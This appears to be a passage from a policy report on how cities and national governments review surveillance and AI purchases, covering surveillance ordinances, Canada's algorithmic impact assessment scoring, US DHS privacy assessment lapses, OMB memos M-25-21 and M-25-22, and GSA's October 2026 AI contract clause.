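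The backlog has since shrunk, to 24 technologies by July 2026, but the exemptions make it hard to say how much of the reduction came from review. Castañares reports that three privacy advocates sued over surveillance at the city's Pride parade and at Comic-Con, alleging that the police had claimed an emergency exception without any imminent threat. In October 2026 the local ACLU and a group that represents refugees and immigrants asked a state judge to end the city's plate-reader contracts and have the cameras removed (Daylight San Diego, *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego*, 2026).

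The mayor's office took the backlog as proof that the law was too broad. The office's critics could answer that the city never assigned staff to the work. Both are probably right. A definition that covers Google Maps will give a volunteer board more reviews than it can handle, and the council then comes under pressure to exempt risky tools along with trivial ones.

### Purchases that departments dropped or delayed

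Ordinances have also reportedly changed what police departments did. In Somerville, Massachusetts, the police withdrew their requests for licence plate readers and for BriefCam, a video-analysis program, after city councillors pushed back on the impact reports. In neighbouring Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership between the police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. Both accounts come from *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigned for both ordinances, so they are weak evidence unless city records or local reporting confirm them.

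Oakland's case is better documented but less clear-cut. The police wanted a $2.25 million contract with Flock to run 290 plate readers and connect private cameras to the system. The Privacy Advisory Commission declined to endorse the plan because Flock had a history of giving federal agencies access. Briefly's *Oakland council committee rejects Flock surveillance camera expansion* reports that the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2 in November 2025, which kept the contract from advancing. Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that the full council had seemed ready to ignore the commission's advice and that two commissioners had resigned the week before.

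A tied committee vote causes a delay that the full council can later overcome. Plate readers were still under discussion in June 2026, when the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed a revised police policy for them. It is also unclear how much the ordinance contributed to the delay. It gave opponents a public review and an official body that took their side. But a contract of that size might well have gone to the council under ordinary purchasing rules, and the main public concern was immigration enforcement, which would have drawn a crowd anyway.

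The same caution applies to cities that have since turned against Flock. In July 2026 the technology blog Techdirt reported that dozens of cities were trying to get rid of the company's cameras after public outcry or evidence of misuse. A city doesn't need a surveillance ordinance to cancel a contract, so these cancellations would be evidence for approval rules only if cities with ordinances cancelled more often, or sooner, than similar cities without them.

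Berkeley's police had separate proposals for fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones, all from Flock, which already supplied their plate readers. In its review, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) pointed out that together these would put the department's entire active surveillance system on one company's platform. The board had received the main contract on the afternoon of 10 March and could review it only briefly. A council that votes on tools one at a time could approve each on its merits without ever deciding whether it wants to depend on one supplier for all of them.

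### Do few refusals mean weak oversight?

Approvals far outnumber refusals. The San Francisco audit counts 53 approved policies and reports no rejections, and recent votes have not been close. In June 2026 the Board of Supervisors voted 10–0 for an ordinance that lets the public works department use its drones to find dumped rubbish and for publicity, and add movable cameras to its plate readers to film people dumping illegally. The Board's *Amendments to Public Works Surveillance Technology Policies* contains nearly identical sentences stating that each technology's benefits outweigh its costs, and gives no figures for either.

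A long list of approvals does not establish that approval is a formality, because departments may bring only the proposals they expect to win, having dropped or softened the rest. Crump faced this problem in Seattle, where the police had made no requests at all. Departments may also get what they want without approval, as San Francisco officers did when they asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches.

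The official record can't settle the matter. Under the original rules, San Francisco's annual reports had to summarise every request for the Board's approval, according to the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *19B Ordinance Annual Surveillance Review Definition & Discussion Guide*. A police captain who gave up on a purchase after reading the questionnaire would leave no request to summarise.

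A researcher would therefore need to measure what police departments acquire without relying on what they submit. Payment records, federal grant files and vendors' customer lists would help. The researcher could then compare how purchases changed after cities passed an ordinance with how they changed over the same period in similar cities that passed one later or never did. If ordinances deter purchases, police should buy fewer of the covered tools after the law takes effect, while their purchases of exempt equipment stay about the same. If approval is a formality, neither should change much. If departments are evading the law, their own purchases should fall while they use other agencies' systems more.

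This design is limited because only about 20 cities have passed these laws, and they are politically unusual. The distrust of police that gets an ordinance passed could also make a chief more cautious about buying drones, with or without the ordinance. Comparing covered and exempt tools within the same city reduces this problem, but a chief who fears a scandal will mostly avoid intrusive tools, which tend to be the covered ones.

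Proposition E gets around this problem because it relaxed the rule for one department in one city on a known date. If the approval requirement had been holding back the San Francisco police, they should have started using an unusual number of new tools after March 2024, and other departments should not have. One apparent example is a pilot the police began in October 2024 of GPS tags that officers can fire at a vehicle instead of chasing it. The Board did not approve the policy until April 2026, about 18 months later, by a vote of 9–1.

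However, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* shows that the police had taken this policy to public hearings in the summer of 2024. The technology committee had recommended it in September, a month before the pilot. So the police were already seeking approval, and Proposition E may only have let them start sooner. A full count of what the police adopted before and after Proposition E would be much more informative than this one case. Even then, a researcher would have to allow for new money and a friendlier political climate, since either alone could produce a burst of purchases.

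It would also help to follow individual proposals. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) covers tools that departments plan to buy as well as those they use. A researcher could find out whether each planned purchase led to a vote, a purchase without a vote, or neither. Where it led to neither, emails and interviews might show whether the reason was the ordinance or a lack of money. The same method would test the stories from Somerville and Cambridge. It would miss ideas that staff dropped before anyone wrote them down, although an anonymous survey of police purchasing staff might catch a few.

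Approval can also change the terms of a purchase without stopping it. The policy for the GPS tags requires officers to stop tracking once they have caught the suspect, and it forbids using trackers to enforce bans on reproductive or gender-affirming care. The reviewers may have insisted on those limits, or the police may have included them in the first draft. Comparing first drafts with final policies would answer that for all 53 with little work, and it would measure an effect that a count of refusals leaves out.

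New York's disclosure law could serve as a further comparison because, according to Restore the Fourth, the city charter does not let the council refuse a police technology. If disclosure slowed purchases in New York as much as approval did elsewhere, publicity would be the likely cause, and approval votes would matter less than their supporters think. The comparison could only be suggestive, because New York's police force is much larger than the others.

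Even solid evidence of deterrence would not show whether the deterrence was beneficial. Restore the Fourth attributes part of the effect to police departments not wanting to go through the process. A merely tedious process will discourage a harmless device for counting park visitors as readily as a network of plate readers, and perhaps more readily, because parks staff don't want a people counter enough to write two long documents about it. Researchers would have to check whether the projects departments abandoned were riskier than the ones that went ahead.

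## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work, and does it stop anything?

In an algorithmic impact assessment, the agency that wants a system also judges it, whereas a city council rules on proposals that somebody else wrote. Canada's federal government runs one of the best-known schemes. A department answers a questionnaire about an automated system, and the resulting score determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The assessment is due before the system goes live, which can be long after the department has paid for it. Departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, and there seems to be no public case of one stopping a system.

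### Which systems Canada's rules cover

The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and management, sets the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that a department uses to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a permit or may enter the country.

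A system can still be covered by the rules when a human makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software that summarises an applicant's file for an officer and tools that screen job applicants' CVs are covered. Chatbots that direct people to government websites and programs that check forms for blank fields are not. The type of technology doesn't matter, so even a simple rule-based program is covered if it stands in for somebody's judgement. A program that applies an age limit written in law is not covered.

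The directive applies to about 97 institutions. It does not cover national security systems or the tax agency, which is excluded because of its founding law. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a central review board for an exception.

### From answers to a score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to manage that risk. Each answer carries points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum for each area of risk. The last column of the table below gives invented scores for a department that wants software to read disability benefit applications and recommend approval or denial to an officer.

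| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw score | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The mitigation answers are scored separately, up to a maximum of 77 points. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, which means 62 or more, the tool takes 15% off the raw score to get the final score. Otherwise, the final score is the raw score.

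The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The duties in this table come from the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
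| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | Made by a human | Made by a human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Suppose the benefits department scores 61 for mitigation. It gets no deduction, so its score stays at 92 out of 169, or 54%, and the system is at Level III. A human must make every final decision, and the deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department, must approve the launch.

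Suppose the department adds one safeguard, bringing its mitigation score to 62. The tool then deducts 15% from the impact score, which falls to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, where it may decide applications by itself and needs no special approval.

This result is strange because the first 61 points had no effect on the score, and the extra point could have come from better protection of personal data, which is useful but doesn't replace an officer reading the file. The deduction only changes the level of systems near a boundary. A raw score of 120, for example, means Level III with or without it. But a department whose system is near a boundary has a good reason to look for a few more mitigation points, and it fills in the answers itself.

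Unknown answers can also lower the score, because the Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where it denies the department credit, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low. If the benefits department could not answer risk questions worth eight points, perhaps because the vendor would not explain its model, its raw score would fall from 92 to 84. That is just under 50%, so the system would be rated Level II without any deduction. A safer rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the answer is known.

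### Due before launch, not before purchase

Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of a project's design phase, so that the result can guide the work, and again before using the system with real clients, to check that the answers still describe what they built. They publish the second version.

A department must also consult its lawyers at the concept stage, before it develops or buys anything. But the directive's binding deadline for the assessment is when the system goes into production, not when the department signs the contract. A department can therefore choose a vendor, sign the contract, pay and configure the software before it completes the final assessment. By then it has lost much of its leverage over the vendor.

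The directive softens this a little by setting contract terms. Under the 2023 text, a department that licenses proprietary software must ensure that the government can access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and can authorise outsiders to do so. A department that writes those rights into the contract can still examine the software after buying it.

A pilot counts as "production" if its results affect real clients, so a department can't avoid an assessment just by calling a system a pilot. Tests on sample data don't count. A department also needs to do a new assessment when it upgrades a system's analytical abilities, applies the system to a different group of people or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and minor retraining don't require one.

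The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) tightened the publication rules by requiring departments to publish the assessment before launch. Departments with existing systems had until April 2024 to meet the new requirements. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the 2025 amendments, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk under Canadian rules.

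### How many assessments there should be

Departments were slow to start carrying out algorithmic impact assessments. The Globe and Mail found only one, submitted by the Treasury Board, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The newspaper also found that National Defence had failed to carry out either a privacy assessment or an algorithmic one. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* later reported a total of two. Researchers put the total at 18 in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 by August 2024.

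Whether 22 is a bad number depends on how many systems the directive covers. The nearest thing to a list is the federal AI register, which the government launched in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, of which about 39% (roughly 160) were in production.

Dividing 22 by 160 gives 14%, but this is not the departments' compliance rate, because many of the 160 do not contribute to decisions about anyone. Some belong to exempt bodies such as the tax agency, and others may predate the directive. The two counts are also 15 months apart.

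A better denominator might be the number of systems that use personal information, since most decisions about people depend on it. About 21% of the register's entries, or some 88 systems, are listed as using it, though some of these are still in development. Another 24% do not specify their data. The register also omits automated systems that the directive covers but that aren't AI, and only 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations appear in it. So the number of systems that need an assessment could be well above or below 88.

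Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. An internal tool can easily fall under the directive, so this may not explain the shortage of assessments. For example, the register includes software that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Only officials use it, but the result matters a great deal to the employer and the worker. Since 2023 the directive has also covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring.

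These figures suggest, at most, that departments have probably skipped some assessments. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa seems to agree, writing in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are supposed to be available on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". Someone could settle the question by checking which of the 160 systems in production the directive covers and looking for each one's assessment.

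The Secretariat itself had doubts about compliance. Its fourth review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance, five years after the directive came into force. Staff proposed that a senior official send the Secretariat a signed summary of how each system meets the rules before it launches, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly overview. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendments that followed in June 2025 as strengthening "senior-level accountability".

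Late filings are even harder to count. Before April 2023, publishing an assessment after launch may not have broken any rule, and there seems to be no public tally of late filings since then.

As in San Francisco, projects that staff abandon leave little trace. A department publishes only the final assessment, so if managers dropped a project because of a poor score at the design stage, nobody outside the department would know.

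But the Canadian scheme is also less able than a city council to refuse a system. No score rules a system out. A very high score brings more duties and requires more senior approval, but the decision leaves the department only at Level IV. At Level III, the deputy head approves a system for the department he or she runs. The penalty for ignoring the directive is whatever the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the law on financial administration.

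The 2024 review proposed a list of uses that the government should not allow at all, such as police action against a person based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a list would do more to stop bad systems than any adjustment to the points, because a department could not get a banned use approved by adding mitigation measures.

### An American rule with an earlier deadline

The United States has had a stricter deadline for much longer, one that on paper amounts to full approval before acquisition. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles information about identifiable people.

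In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service, all parts of the department, had broken this rule. They had bought and used smartphone location data from commercial vendors without the approved assessments the law required.

The inspector general blamed weak internal controls and a departmental privacy office that "did not follow or enforce its own privacy policies", according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. CBP told FedScoop that its own privacy staff and lawyers oversaw a small group that began evaluating the data in 2018 (*ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*). The agency bought the technology without the document the law required, even though its experts had been looking at it for years.

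The report recommended that CBP and ICE stop using the data until they had approved assessments. ICE refused, according to ExposeFacts' *ICE, CBP, Secret Service All Illegally Used Smartphone Location Data*, though it later sought the approvals. CBP let its contracts expire and eventually published an assessment of its past use of the data, which could inform the public but came too late to affect the purchase. FedScoop's *CBP issues privacy impact assessment for past commercial telemetry data usage* reported that CBP no longer collects the data but still uses what it kept.

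The inspector general had found a similar lapse with cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate nearby phones. ICE investigators used them without an approved privacy assessment. HSToday reported that officials attributed the slow review to limited resources and staff changes. As in San Diego, the reviewers could not keep up, but ICE used the devices without waiting for approval.

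Nate Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, argued that agencies following the proper process for the location data could only have concluded that its effect on privacy was "extreme". Even if he is right, they might still have gone ahead with the purchase. The law requires an agency to assess the effect on privacy, and it can accurately describe a serious intrusion and then decide that the intrusion is worthwhile.

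These cases show that an early deadline is not enough if the agency can sign a contract without proof that the assessment exists. The simplest fix would be to make the approved document a condition of payment. It also mattered who was checking. The department's privacy office had let the purchases through, but an inspector general independent of the agencies found the violation.

### Connecticut, New South Wales and the European Union

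A 2023 Connecticut law, Public Act 23-16, comes closer to a veto than Canada's directive. From February 2024, it barred state agencies from putting an AI system into use without first assessing whether it would lead to unlawful discrimination. The agency still does the assessment itself, but it may not use the system if the agency head concludes that it would lead to such discrimination. Like Canada's directive, the law requires the assessment before use, not before purchase.

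New South Wales, in Australia, introduced its framework in 2022. Agencies assess their own AI projects and send the more expensive or riskier ones to a separate review committee. Like San José's risk tiers, this focuses outside review on the projects with the highest stakes.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must send the results to a supervisory authority but do not need its approval to proceed. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, calls for authorities that can act before harm occurs and for funding for public participation.

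This duty will not apply to public bodies until 2 December 2027, because the EU has delayed the date for high-risk systems of this kind by 16 months from 2 August 2026. Tech Jack Solutions described the delay while it was still provisional. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*), and the member states' governments also approved it.

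Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, some Dutch government bodies tried a fundamental rights assessment on 15 of their algorithms, with help from researchers at Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities. Outside help is useful for an agency's first assessment, since its staff may not know which questions they are answering badly.

### Can an agency judge its own system?

Governments have copied the impact assessment many times since the US passed its National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. An assessment is meant to make officials think about a project's effects while they can still change it, and to leave a record that others can use to hold them to account. Both aims depend on officials answering honestly.

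In Canada, the official responsible for the assessment is normally also responsible for the programme that will use the system, and many of the questions require judgement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which gave officials no room to explain their answers. The assessment's 2025 update added more space for explanations, which makes optimistic answers easier to spot if someone reads them.

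Peer review is the main outside check. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one expert must examine any system at Level II or above, and the department must publish the findings or a summary before launch. But the 2023 directive lets the department consult a contractor it pays, and it does not require the reviewer's consent, so the department could launch the system despite a critical review.

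Even an honest official has no agreed standard of harm to measure a system against. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that people construct an "impact", rather than simply find it, when they decide which effects to measure and who must answer for them. As an example, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a test that requires a face recognition system's accuracy to differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. A system could pass and still misidentify the same woman repeatedly, and the test would not record her distress or any money she lost.

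Canada's scoring has the same weakness. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, while those about the system's impact on people are worth up to 52. There may be a good reason for that, but the weights reflect a choice about what matters, and different weights would put some systems in different levels. The benefits department's score of 54% does not measure how many people will wrongly lose their benefits. The formula does not require an estimate of that number, which is probably what an applicant would most want to know.

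Defenders of the assessments can reply that the main benefit comes from filling in the questionnaire, not from the score, because it forces programme staff, lawyers and engineers to talk to each other, and they get better at it with practice. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* offers some support for this. It found that mixed teams produced better assessments, but also that nearly half of the published assessments came from one department, immigration.

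The immigration department has probably learned a lot from its assessments. The remaining dozen or so assessments came from at most a dozen or so other institutions, so more than 80 of the roughly 97 institutions that the directive covers had published none. Some of those may have had nothing to assess, but the rest were not building expertise by doing assessments.

The argument about records is stronger. The government assembled its AI register partly from published assessments, so they have already helped outsiders learn which systems exist. The assessments can also reveal problems that the score doesn't reflect. One Government of Canada *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* document covers software that finds employment insurance files where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can skip them. The system scored 30 for risk and 29 for mitigation under an older version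 of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. The department said officers would do the recalculation if a client asked about their file. But Level I requires no notice, so a client whose file the software wrongly set aside might not know to ask.

A union or a journalist could find that gap by reading the document and press the department to fix it, but the department would not have to agree. Young and Kneese (2025) studied an assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, they say the most important question is how an organisation responds to the evidence. In Canada, a department can keep a Level I system running despite such a complaint, without outside approval.

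## What must US federal agencies do before they buy AI, and do they do it?

US federal agencies must look for risks in an AI system before they buy it and put safeguards in place before they use it for important decisions. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, set out these duties in two April 2025 memos, M-25-22 on buying AI and M-25-21 on using it. Compliance has been mixed. When the deadline for the safeguards passed in April 2026, some agencies had documented them for every important system, others were still working on them, and five departments had published no update.

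The memos replaced two that the Biden administration issued in 2024, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on buying, and kept many of their safeguards. A later memo, M-26-04, carries out an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In March 2026, GSA (2026) rewrote its internal AI directive to follow all three current memos.

### Which purchases the buying memo covers

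OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to nearly all federal agencies. It covers contracts solicited on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts only when the agency uses an option to renew or extend them. A five-year contract from August 2025 with no such options could run until 2030 without coming under the memo, although the rules on AI use would still apply to the system.

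The memo exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. It also exempts AI bought for research, unless the research is meant to produce an application for the agency itself.

Another exemption covers common commercial products that contain AI. An agency has to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses that don't involve AI. A word processor that corrects spelling passes both tests and is exempt. But if the agency is buying the word processor mainly for its AI, the memo probably applies.

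AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work is exempt too. If an agency hires a firm to sort applications, and the firm's staff decide on their own to give the job to an AI agent, the agency has not bought AI under the memo. The agency must still consider whether its contracts should require vendors to disclose such use.

The body of M-25-22 does not mention AI agents, and it does not specifically tell buyers to ask which systems an agent can access or what it can change in them.

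### From the first plan to the signed contract

The memo mixes duties, which it marks with "must", and advice, which it marks with "should" or "encouraged". The table separates them.

| Stage | Must | Should, or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify foreseeable uses and, as far as practicable, decide whether any is high-impact | Bring together a team from different specialities |
| Market research | No specific duty | See the product demonstrated in realistic conditions |
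| Inviting bids | Disclose any likely high-impact use, when practicable, and say what documents vendors will have to supply | Ask for protection against dependence on one vendor |
| Choosing a vendor | Test the products on offer, as far as practicable | Check the bids for risks that nobody had identified |
| Writing the contract | Include terms on data, privacy, dependence on the vendor, high-impact safeguards and regular testing | Require new versions to meet performance standards; consider requiring notice of new AI features |
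| Launch and use | Get an authorization to operate before deployment; oversee the system | Review its value periodically; decide in advance what would justify ending its use |
| End of contract | No specific duty | Work with the vendor to keep access to data |

If the Agriculture Department wanted to replace the fraud-detection system that led it to disqualify Muslim East African grocers in 2002, it would start by assembling a team. Every agency must have a procedure for assembling one, but the memo says only that agencies "should" follow it, depending on the purchase. A civil rights specialist on the team might ask whether people everywhere shop alone and by car, which a fraud analyst might take for granted. The team must look for risks to nine principles for government AI from an earlier executive order.

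The department must then decide, as far as it can, whether the system is likely to be high-impact. This should be easy, because fraud detection in government benefits is presumed to be high-impact. A department that knows early that it will need an impact assessment can make vendors promise the necessary information while they still want the sale. If it wrongly decides that the system isn't high-impact, it will ask for less information and may discover what is missing only after signing the contract.

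The memo's testing rules are its biggest improvement on the city purchases that Johnson and colleagues studied, where staff often could not try a product before signing for it. Agencies must test what vendors offer before choosing, unless that is impracticable, and contracts must let the agency keep testing the system regularly afterwards. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, and the vendor should not have access to that data.

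Even so, a system can do well on a test by repeating errors in the test data. If the Agriculture Department's records still listed the grocers as proven cheats, a new system that made the same mistake would score well.

The contract terms are weaker for changes to the product. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring notice before the vendor adds AI features. So a contract could comply with the memo and still let a vendor, without warning the agency, turn a drafting tool into one that sends emails on its own.

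An authorization to operate is compulsory, but agencies grant it after they have awarded the contract and committed to a vendor. It covers the information system as a whole and does not replace the separate decision to accept the risks of a particular use of AI.

Under memo M-25-22, agencies must let the relevant officials review planned AI purchases and "provide any feedback", but the memo does not require any official's consent before the purchase. An agency can go further, as GSA does with its committee that reviews every AI request.

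### Seven safeguards for high-impact AI

OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), contains the stricter rules. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on critical infrastructure and on people's access to housing, credit and government services. AI can be high-impact even when a human makes the final decision.

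The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing visa applicants and disciplining federal employees. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

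1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects how people will really use it, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. complete an AI impact assessment before deployment, and update it periodically;
3. monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
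7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also state in it when it will reassess the system, including after a significant modification. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment produces no score, so an agency can't escape a duty by earning one more point, but two agencies could treat the same product quite differently.

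Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments must go to the official who accepts the risk and signs the document, but that official can sign despite any criticism.

The memo's requirements depend on use rather than purchase, so they also cover systems that an agency already owns or builds for itself, and new high-impact uses of old software. The weakness, as in Canada, is that an agency can sign a contract and pay before the assessment is due. M-25-22 reduces this problem by requiring an earlier but much less thorough review.

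If a use does not comply, the agency must stop using that AI function. As written, this is a stronger sanction than any in Canada's directive, which leaves the consequences to the Treasury Board.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the seven safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead. The agency must keep a central record of the certification and must still apply the safeguards where practicable. When possible, it must also let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out.

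The memo sets no maximum length for a limited pilot and no maximum number of people it can affect. The Agriculture Department could try its new fraud detector on every grocer in one city, and it would probably argue that grocers suspected of fraud can't be allowed to opt out. A grocer who lost the right to accept food stamps during the trial would be harmed as much as one who lost it after a full rollout.

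Some exemption makes sense because an agency may need a trial to find out what the risks are. But Canada's exemption is better because it covers only pilots that don't affect real clients. The American rule is closer to San Francisco's Proposition E, though Proposition E at least set the police a one-year deadline.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work. The officer can't delegate the decision, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

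Agencies must publish a summary of every waiver, as far as the law allows, which leaves a public record of what they skipped and why. The memo has no such rule for pilot certifications, although a pilot may appear in the inventory of AI uses that most agencies publish each year. The waiver is the better-designed exception, because a pilot lets an agency skip more with less explanation.

### The contract clause of October 2026

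OMB's memos bind only agencies, so agencies need contract terms to pass the duties on to vendors. GSA has written a standard clause for this. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", meaning it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The contracting officer decides whether to add it to existing contracts.

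GSA's AI contract clause covers systems in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists an "agentic system" among the covered products, along with chatbots and document tools. So GSA names agents, which the memo M-25-22 does not. The clause also covers some office software that the memo would exempt as a common commercial product. It does not cover a facial recognition system without a language model, however serious its effects. Tools that a contractor uses only internally are also exempt, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

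GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved vendors from which agencies across the government place orders. The clause would then apply to other agencies' purchases as well as GSA's own.

The most powerful term lets the government suspend use of the language model at any time. GSA's June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. The final version does not require the agency to show that anything has gone wrong, and it overrides conflicting terms of service. But the government holds this power as a customer and has its own reasons to keep the system running. If the city permit office described earlier were federal, its managers would have to be willing to send the reminders by hand while the model was suspended.

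The contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that increases bias, weakens the system's safety guardrails or limits on its behaviour, or makes its answers less accurate or truthful. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the rule does not require advance warning. A contractor that weakened a guardrail and took three weeks to notice the effect could tell the agency four weeks after the change and still comply. An update that only made an agent more capable might not need reporting.

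The rule on replacing a model comes closer to a fresh approval. Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, so the agency can run its usual tests before the switch. The agency has less protection when the contractor relies on another company's model. The contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the new model when it becomes available.

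For agents, the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions that the system records. The summary for a permit agent might show that it searched the database, opened 200 business records and sent 40 emails, which would help an official find out what went wrong. Zava notes that the requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can promise its best efforts to develop it.

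Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement studies at George Washington University's law school, greeted the removal of most of the language about unbiased AI principles with "Hallelujah". Others still worried about political pressure. The clause lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, said she could not define that term (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A vague standard is more worrying when combined with a right to suspend at any time, because an official could use the threat of suspension to influence the output of a vendor's model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the final text left less room for this than the drafts had, but did not rule it out.

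### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven safeguards for their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and it read the inventories they had published (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported the most compliance. It filled in the nine compliance fields in its inventory for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, so the safeguards no longer applied to them.

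Those four, about 4% of the 94 uses, are the survey's closest examples of AI systems that the rules stopped. But it is unclear from the reporting whether they had failed a test or were only missing paperwork, and the VA could bring back any that it had not retired.

The Labor Department reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said the tool met every requirement. NASA also had one, and a spokesperson said it had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the other agencies' assurances, including the VA's, because a completed field in a form does not show that anyone did the work well.

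The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot. Its other two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but the inventory did not include information about how people could appeal. The Environmental Protection Agency had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use. Both it and the Energy Department had also reclassified other uses as not high-impact. GSA, which is responsible for helping other agencies buy AI, published an inventory that did not sort its uses by risk.

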